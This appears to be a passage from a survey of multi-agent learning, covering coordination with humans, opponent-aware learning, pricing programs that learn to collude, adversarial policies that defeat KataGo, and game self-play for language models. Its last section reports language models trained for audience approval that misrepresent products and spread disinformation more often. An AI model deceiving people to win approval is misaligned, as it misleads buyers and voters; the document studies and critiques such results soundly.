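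All these comparisons use agents trained with one team's code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) varied details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule to test whether sharing code makes Other-Play look better than it is. In Yokai, pairs of agents averaged 4.89 when they came from the same implementation and 4.85 when they came from different ones, a negligible difference. But one team wrote all the variants, and it dropped 11 of the original 22 because they did poorly even in self-play, so implementations from separate laboratories might differ more.

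### Partners in the kitchen

A human's mistake helps the program in a zero-sum game but hurts both players when they share payoffs. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each. In the zero-sum game, the program chooses a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human errs. In the game with shared payoffs, it chooses the branch that leads to 8 points if both play well, but the human errs and both get 1.

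Researchers built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. Agents trained by self-play or population-based training did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with a model of a human player. In a circular kitchen, they usually expected players to move around it in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. An agent trained with a model of a human player built from recorded games did better. With 60 real users, it beat the other agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

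*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents Fictitious Co-Play, a training method that needs no recordings of people. It trains 32 agents separately through self-play and saves each one at the start, in the middle and at the end of training. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all 96 saved versions, which stay frozen. The separate runs provide different conventions, and the early versions stand in for unskilled partners. The table shows average deliveries per game.

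| Test partner | Trained with all saved versions | Trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Much of the benefit of Fictitious Co-Play comes from practising with partners who play badly. In a study with 114 people, teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained with a model of human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner.

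It also beat agents from a population of 32 that all learned together. Co-learning can reduce the variety the designer wants, because partners who share a reward tend to become alike, whereas frozen agents from separate runs stay different. The comparison does not show how much freezing itself contributed, because the frozen pool also included the beginners.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training an agent on many kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. Kunal Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that this does help self-play agents work with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine training on many kitchens with a frozen pool of partners. Their agent learns across many generated kitchens with partners that also trained across many kitchens. It must also predict what the kitchen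 will look like next, which depends partly on what the partner will do.

Zhang and colleagues first tested this in a simpler task, where two agents must meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, self-play across many layouts scored about half as much as their method. In two Overcooked kitchens, 73 people scored higher with Zhang and colleagues' agent than with any of five alternatives, although four of the alternatives had trained in those kitchens and the agent had not. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores. The partners in the training pool were no more varied than usual. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, the pool scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for a method designed to maximise variety.

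Pool size can matter too. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulates many partners in one network, with most parameters shared among them. In matching games with 50 options per player, every method did poorly in cross-play with a pool of two, and the paper's method improved markedly as the pool grew.

### Why independent learners stop cooperating

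In a common-payoff game, both players at least want the same result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each can gain at the other's expense. Suppose each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. If the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's average payoff is

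−2 − p + 2q

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Gradient learning therefore lowers both players' probabilities of cooperating, p and q, whatever the other player does. If both start at one half, their average payoff falls from −1.5 to −2, even though each step a player takes improves its own payoff against the other's current policy.

In a repeated game, players can also respond to each other's earlier moves. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a if the learner cooperated in the last round and b if it defected. Let γ be the weight the learner gives to the next round. Cooperating once more lowers the learner's reward by 1 now and adds an average of 2γ(a − b) in the next round. With γ = 0.96, cooperation is worthwhile only if a − b is above 0.52. For *tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's last move, the difference is 1. But an untrained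 partner acts much the same whatever happened in the last round, so the difference is close to zero and both players learn to defect. Once the partner always defects, cooperating only lowers the learner's reward.

Mixed interests do not always produce this trap. In Johanson and colleagues' fruit market, the simulation carries out a swap when two agents' offers are compatible, so both benefit at the same time. Independent learners discovered trade there, although this depended on design choices such as the available bartering actions.

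### Learning that anticipates learning

An ordinary gradient treats the partner's policy as fixed, so it ignores the main benefit of rewarding cooperation, which is that the partner may learn to cooperate more. Jakob Foerster and colleagues included this effect in *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), published in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' policy parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A LOLA learner predicts that its partner will take the step η∇₂V₂, where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and updates its own parameters by

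θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁]

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the learner's policy would alter the partner's next step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the partner's policy would affect the learner's return.

Suppose a learner in the repeated dilemma has a partner that cooperates half the time whatever happens. The learner becomes 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the partner cooperates and 10 points less likely after it defects. The learner still cooperates as often as before overall, so the ordinary gradient does not favor the change. But the change adds 2 × 0.96 × 0.2, or about 0.38, to the partner's incentive to cooperate, and LOLA's gradient includes this effect.

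In matching pennies, the same formula gives x ← x + δ(y − ηx). If δ equals η, this is the extragradient update, which makes the players spiral inward. Anticipating the other side's learning can therefore stop the circling in a zero-sum game and support cooperation in a mixed-motive one.

In Foerster and colleagues' repeated dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up losing about 2 per round, while two LOLA learners lost only about 1.1 and mostly played something close to tit-for-tat. But LOLA requires the partner's parameters or an estimate of them, and it looks only one learning step ahead. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Alistair Letcher and colleagues showed in 2019 that in some games each LOLA learner acts as if the other will give way, and both do worse than ordinary learners would.

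Later methods drop the explicit formula. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) give a sequence model (a network that processes long histories) a record of many games with the same partner. The partner's learning is visible in this record, so the model can discover, without calculating second derivatives, how its own behaviour influences that learning.

Marissa Weis and colleagues (2026) train sequence models with varied partners, without separating fast learners from slow ones. Each model has to work out during play whom it is facing and adjust. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, because a partner can teach it that giving in is the better option. When two such models meet, each tries to shape the other in this way, and the mutual pressure leads them to cooperate. The mechanism depends on varied partners, because a model that always met the same one would not need to adapt during play.

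### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Researchers can use the board game Diplomacy to compare opposed and mixed interests under nearly the same rules. Seven powers move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and all players reveal their orders at once. An attack on an equally strong defender fails unless another unit supports it, and the supporting unit may belong to another power. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they can signal only through their orders.

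Anton Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without data from human games. DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. A version trained for the full seven-player game did poorly against six programs trained on human games, and a program trained on human games did poorly against six copies of DORA. The two kinds of program had apparently learned different conventions.

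With standard scoring, the seven players' scores add up to a constant, so the full game is also literally zero-sum. But two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, and an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees its player anything. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the full game is also much larger.

Bakhtin and colleagues' next program, Diplodocus (2022), combined self-play with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. The same kind of penalty, for departing from a reference policy, stabilizes learning in Stratego, but in Diplodocus the reference also helps the program predict which conventions its opponents will use. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo rating.

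### Adversaries that sabotage themselves

Training cooperative agents with an adversary that looks for their weaknesses can fail to make them less fragile, because when payoffs are shared the adversary can lower the victim's payoff very easily. Suppose two players earn 1 each for choosing the same side, left or right, and nothing for choosing different sides. Either can instead walk out, and each walkout subtracts 1 from both payoffs. An adversary rewarded for the victim's losses walks out every time. The victim then loses 1 whichever side it chooses, so it learns nothing about coordinating, as in disengagement.

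Niklas Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage* in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025). The adversary acts against its own interest in the underlying game, which no sensible partner would do. To prevent this, they restrict the adversary to policies that would be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out walking out, because choosing either side earns more whatever the partner does. The adversary can still go right against a victim that always goes left, because going right is the best response to a partner who goes right. This exposes a real weakness in the victim, which might meet a partner who goes right.

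*Rational policy gradient* enforces this rule by giving each adversary a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximize its reward when playing with its manipulator. The manipulator pursues the hostile goal by influencing what the adversary learns, using techniques derived from LOLA. In the example, the manipulator goes right, the adversary learns to do the same, and the victim then faces a partner with an unfamiliar convention. However, the restriction leaves the victim unprepared for a partner who is malicious or acts at random.

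### Pricing programs that avoid competition

Cooperation between learners can also harm people outside the game. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published a study of two simulated sellers whose pricing programs learned by trial and error. Each product costs 1 to make, and buyers can choose either seller or buy nothing. The profits below are calculated from the study's standard demand formula.

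| Prices | Profit per period | Share of buyers who buy |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 0.22 each | 94% |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 0.34 each | 73% |
| One charges 1.92 and the other 1.66 | 0.20 and 0.41 | 84% |

The sellers face something much like a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better when both keep prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Buyers benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate.

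The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They could remember the last period's prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. Their profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The brief price war made the initial cut unprofitable, much as tit-for-tat makes defection unprofitable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

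Independent learners usually end up defecting in the repeated dilemma, so these programs' high prices are surprising. Critics argue that the prices may come from incomplete learning. An ordinary Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programs that also work out what other prices would have earned settle much closer to competitive prices. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attribute high prices to too little exploration rather than to sophisticated strategy. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues add that the learning is too slow to matter in practice, because it takes hundreds of thousands of periods. At one price change an hour, 500,000 periods would last 57 years.

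The price wars favour Calvano and colleagues' interpretation, as does their finding that profits fell when the programs gave less weight to the future. But Asker and colleagues' result shows that the outcome depends heavily on the learning rule, so other pricing programs will not necessarily learn to collude. Buyers pay higher prices whether the cause is genuine collusion or incomplete learning, but the cause matters in competition law, where regulators usually look for an agreement. It also matters to designers, because better exploration would fix incomplete learning but might not stop genuine collusion.

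Evidence from real markets suggests that the concern extends beyond simulations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in pricing patterns, and could not observe what the programs had learned.

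LOLA, a learner designed to escape the prisoner's dilemma, could also help two sellers avoid competing on price. WaltzRL rewards its cooperating models for the quality of the answer the user receives, but the sellers' rewards do not include what buyers lose.

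## How the trained agents fare with outsiders and on other tasks

Agents that train against each other practise only in the situations their own group creates. In Hanabi and Overcooked, agents trained together played worse with unfamiliar partners because their practice had been too narrow. An outsider can do more damage in a zero-sum game, because it gains by finding situations the agents didn't encounter in training.

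### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained in pairs for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each robot had trained against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, so it already had the protection of a pool of past opponents. In one game, "You Shall Not Pass", a runner wins by crossing a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it.

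The attack freezes the runner and trains a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for the final result. Because the runner no longer learns, its behaviour is part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The attacker could observe the runner's actions but not its weights. Training the blocker took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner.

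The new blocker never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually falls over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by fixing that part of the runner's input at a typical starting value. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
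| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

Blinding the runner makes it play worse against a normal blocker but protects it almost completely against the adversary, so the adversary must be winning through what the runner sees. Strange behaviour alone is not enough to win, since a blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games.

The attack worked less well elsewhere. In sumo wrestling a player that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than normal opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions it can use to confuse its victim (15 values instead of 24), though a four-legged body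 is probably also harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to handle the normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first. Because the first adversary's tactics no longer worked well, the new ones had to trip the runner by lying in its way.

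### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

These robots were clumsy to begin with, and a more capable agent might not have had this weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search procedure uses both to look ahead. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

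The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It faced early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, then ones with more search.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues added a fixed rule against early passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%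 for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

This *cyclic attack* also works on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last two rows are based on few games, and the true value of the 72% win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%, but even at 58% the adversary wins more often than it loses.

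The adversary that beats KataGo is otherwise a very poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture suggests that such cycles should become rarer as skill increases, so a cycle that includes both a superhuman program and a very weak one fits that picture poorly.

People can copy the attack too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. The attack also works against programs the adversary never trained against, though the adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

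### Why strength in self-play is not low exploitability

If the players take each colour equally often, the value of Go is a win rate of 0.5. An adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.473. This is close to the maximum of 0.5, even though KataGo plays far better than any human.

The two measures diverge because self-play averages over the positions that copies of the program reach, while exploitability depends on the worst position an opponent can force. Suppose a flaw decides one self-play game in 100,000. Repairing it would change the win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, far too little to influence training. An opponent that can steer every game into the flaw wins every time. The rarer a flaw is in self-play, the less training pushes the program to repair it, but an opponent who looks for the flaw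 can still exploit it.

The attack proves that KataGo's policy is not an equilibrium policy, so the minimax theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Self-play may have reached a point where no small change to either copy would help it. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even in that case, because an adversary that starts from random weights begins far from the habits the two copies share.

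### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for about 1,155 more processor days, and its win rate at 4,096 visits recovered to 47%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence along with two others. In the first, *iterated adversarial training*, KataGo trained over nine rounds against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. This is zero-sum co-evolution with the two sides training in turn. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods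 of the board step by step, with a *vision transformer*, which can combine information from distant parts of the board directly.

| Defended program | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo in 2022) | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2023 | original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | new "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
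| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows cannot be used to rank the defences, because they differ in how much search the program used and how long the adversary trained. But more training on hand-written positions did not steadily weaken the attack. The December 2023 and May 2024 versions had more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 version, and adversaries trained for longer still beat them more often than not. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking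 one back.

Nine rounds of co-evolution helped more, but only when the program also searched deeply. At 256 visits, the separately trained adversary was winning over 60% of games after 500 processor days, sooner than the original adversary had managed against the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, its win rate stalled at 4% after about 1,400 processor days. The ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and training it over all the rounds took about a quarter as much computation as training the defended program. Deep search would therefore probably protect this program against an attacker with limited computation, but not against one who trained for much longer.

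In Miconi's terms, the nine rounds produced historical progress but not global progress. With enough search, each new KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, because its training data still included games against all of them. But nearly every new attack was another version of the cyclic attack. The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A human defender would hardly notice these differences, but KataGo had to learn to counter each variation more or less from scratch.

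Tseng and colleagues found that learning to stop a known attack takes little computation, whereas training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender. They suggest finding faster ways to generate attacks and trying training methods other than plain self-play, such as PSRO or the regularised method behind DeepNash. These suggestions are reasonable, but PSRO remained highly exploitable in Rudolph and colleagues' much smaller games.

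The vision transformer is useful mostly for testing whether convolutional networks cause the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that these networks learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule breaks down on large rings. The transformer program played at about the level of top humans but was vulnerable to the same attack. At 512 visits, it even lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. Self-play remains a possible cause, since an opponent with the same blind spots gives a program no reason to explore them, but the weakness could also be common to neural networks in general.

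### Language models that play tic-tac-toe and poker

A specialised attacker matters less if the game is only a training exercise for something else. The hide-and-seek agents carried over little to new tasks, but language models start with far more general knowledge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained them on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker with three cards) and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on mathematics and science questions. (Bo Liu led this work. Mickel Liu, who led the work on Self-RedTeam, is a co-author.)

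One model plays both sides (self-play), with its role given in the prompt. It reasons in writing before each move and earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This scoring makes even the negotiation game zero-sum, although real negotiations often leave both sides better off.

Learning from such rewards normally involves subtracting a *baseline*, an average reward, so that the model learns from results that are better or worse than usual. In zero-sum self-play a single baseline for both roles is useless, because the two rewards always cancel and their average is always zero. *Role-conditioned advantage estimation* keeps a separate running average b for each role in each game and learns from the difference:

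b ← 0.95b + 0.05R  and  A = R − b

where R is the reward. Suppose the first player in some game averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. With a single baseline, the update reinforces whatever the first player does and discourages whatever the second does, on average, merely because of who moved first. With separate baselines, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, and a loss as −1.4 and −0.6. Absolute Zero's comparison of each response with others in the same role serves the same purpose.

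Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With it, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The table shows average scores on eight reasoning benchmarks. The middle column is for models that imitated 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
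|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training included no mathematics problems, so gains of 10 points are surprising. Liu and colleagues argue that the models learn habits from the games that are useful elsewhere. They had GPT-4.1 look for three such habits in the models' reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

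Other figures from the same experiments suggest that much of the gain came from abilities the models already had. Training on poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, which is 9.4 of the 10.5 points, and a three-card game seems unlikely to teach that much mathematics. The large gains are all in base models, which have not learned to follow instructions. The two models that had received further training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

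The game results support the same conclusion. Before training, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program making random moves won 24.5%. After training on all three games, its win rate averaged 59.5% across six games, three of which were new to it. The ordinary instruction-tuned version averaged 57.6% without this training. In Pig Dice, one of the new games, the base model won 0.2% and every trained version won at least 97%. This looks more like learning to give a usable answer than learning to reason about dice.

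This doubt is sharper because Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that even spurious rewards, such as random ones, can raise some Qwen models' mathematics scores by strengthening habits the models already have. Liu and colleagues reply that their model collapsed when trained against an opponent that moves at random, and that a fixed Gemini opponent helped less than self-play did. The first result is not decisive, because the better player still usually wins against a random opponent, so the rewards are not random. Assigning wins by coin toss in otherwise normal self-play would be a more direct test.

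The comparison with fixed opponents is more useful for judging whether the opponent should keep learning. Training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite or Mistral Small 3 helped at first and then levelled off, while self-play kept improving the model. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini's fixed habits, but the win rate would also rise if the model were getting better at the game. In self-play, the model's win rate against a slightly older copy of itself stayed at 51% to 52%, which doesn't by itself show progress.

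Disengagement is another possible explanation, because the model at first lost every game to Gemini, whereas it is always evenly matched against a copy of itself. The advantage of self-play may therefore come from close games rather than from an opponent that adapts. The experiment also cannot show whether opposed payoffs caused the gains, because all three training games were zero-sum. Liu and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work.

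### Models that compete for an audience

Training can also change how a model behaves towards people who are not players. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts that an audience would prefer. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

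For each item, the model writes two messages, and 20 simulated people choose between them. GPT-4o-mini plays all 20, each with its own short biography. The simpler training method teaches the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, called *text feedback*, also teaches it to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

The trained models became slightly more persuasive. With text feedback, their win rates against their untrained versions were between 50.5% and 57.5%. El and Zou checked only one case with real people, who also favored the trained model, choosing the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

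GPT-4o then checked the messages for misconduct. The second and third columns below show the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns show the relative change, averaged over both models and both training methods, for the original audience and then for a second audience that El and Zou described only by facts such as age and income.

| Misconduct | Qwen | Llama | Original audience | Second audience |
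|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9 to 1.3 | 2.3 to 2.6 | +29% | +18% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 to 7.2 | 5.1 to 6.4 | +25% | 0% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 to 29.9 | 23.0 to 25.0 | +10% | +19% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.0 to 1.4 | +22% | −6% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7 to 4.8 | 7.8 to 5.5 | +71% | +9% |

The relative increases sound worse than the absolute ones. In their summary, El and Zou report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. This is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. The average rise of 71% in social media disinformation is also misleading, because Qwen's rate nearly tripled from a very low level while Llama's fell. When the two models' posts are counted together, the rate rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, an increase of about 9%.

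Only product misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose in every combination of model, training method and audience. Populist rhetoric isn't necessarily false, so the most consistent evidence of growing dishonesty is the small rise in product misrepresentation in sales pitches. People checked GPT-4o's judgement on 20 messages for each kind of misconduct and mostly agreed with it, but 20 are too few to establish its accuracy when the rates are one or two in a hundred.

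Persuasion and dishonesty did not always rise together either. Qwen misrepresented products more often, though its sales pitches hardly became more persuasive. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate.

Selecting the more popular message may not be the whole cause. Suppose a share m of the model's messages contain a false claim, and that a false message always beats a true one. The winner of a pair is then false whenever at least one of the two is, which happens with probability

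1 − (1 − m)² = 2m − m²

A model that learned to copy the winners exactly could therefore at most double its rate of false claims. For Qwen's posts, that limit is 3.3%, but the rate after text feedback was 4.8%. Repeated measurements varied by only about 0.1 points, so something else must have contributed. Predicting the audience's thoughts may have taught the model what kinds of detail people like, or training on its own writing may have made it follow the source article less closely. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate these effects from those of the audience's preferences.

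El and Zou attribute the harm to competitive pressure, but their training contains little competition. Both messages come from the same model, the audience never learns, and no rival adapts to what the model writes. If the audience simply likes some messages more than others, choosing the one it prefers from each pair is an ordinary way to train for approval. A seller with no competitors would have the same incentive to exaggerate if its reward depended on approval and not on truth. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effects of rewards that leave out accuracy.

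To measure the effect of competition, researchers would have to vary the rival and the reward separately, with and without a penalty for false claims. Competition could even discourage lying in settings where a rival can expose false claims. In El and Zou's experiment, one trained model advertised a smartwatch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned silicone. No rival could point this out, and the simulated customers could not check.

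The results also don't show that competitive training changes how a model behaves on other tasks. El and Zou's subtitle uses the phrase "emergent misalignment", which Jan Betley and colleagues introduced for models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behave badly in other areas too. El and Zou tested their models on new products, candidates and articles, but the tasks were the ones the models had trained on. To test for spillover, researchers could train copies of one model on competitive and cooperative versions of the same game, then compare how the copies treat strangers in an unrelated game.
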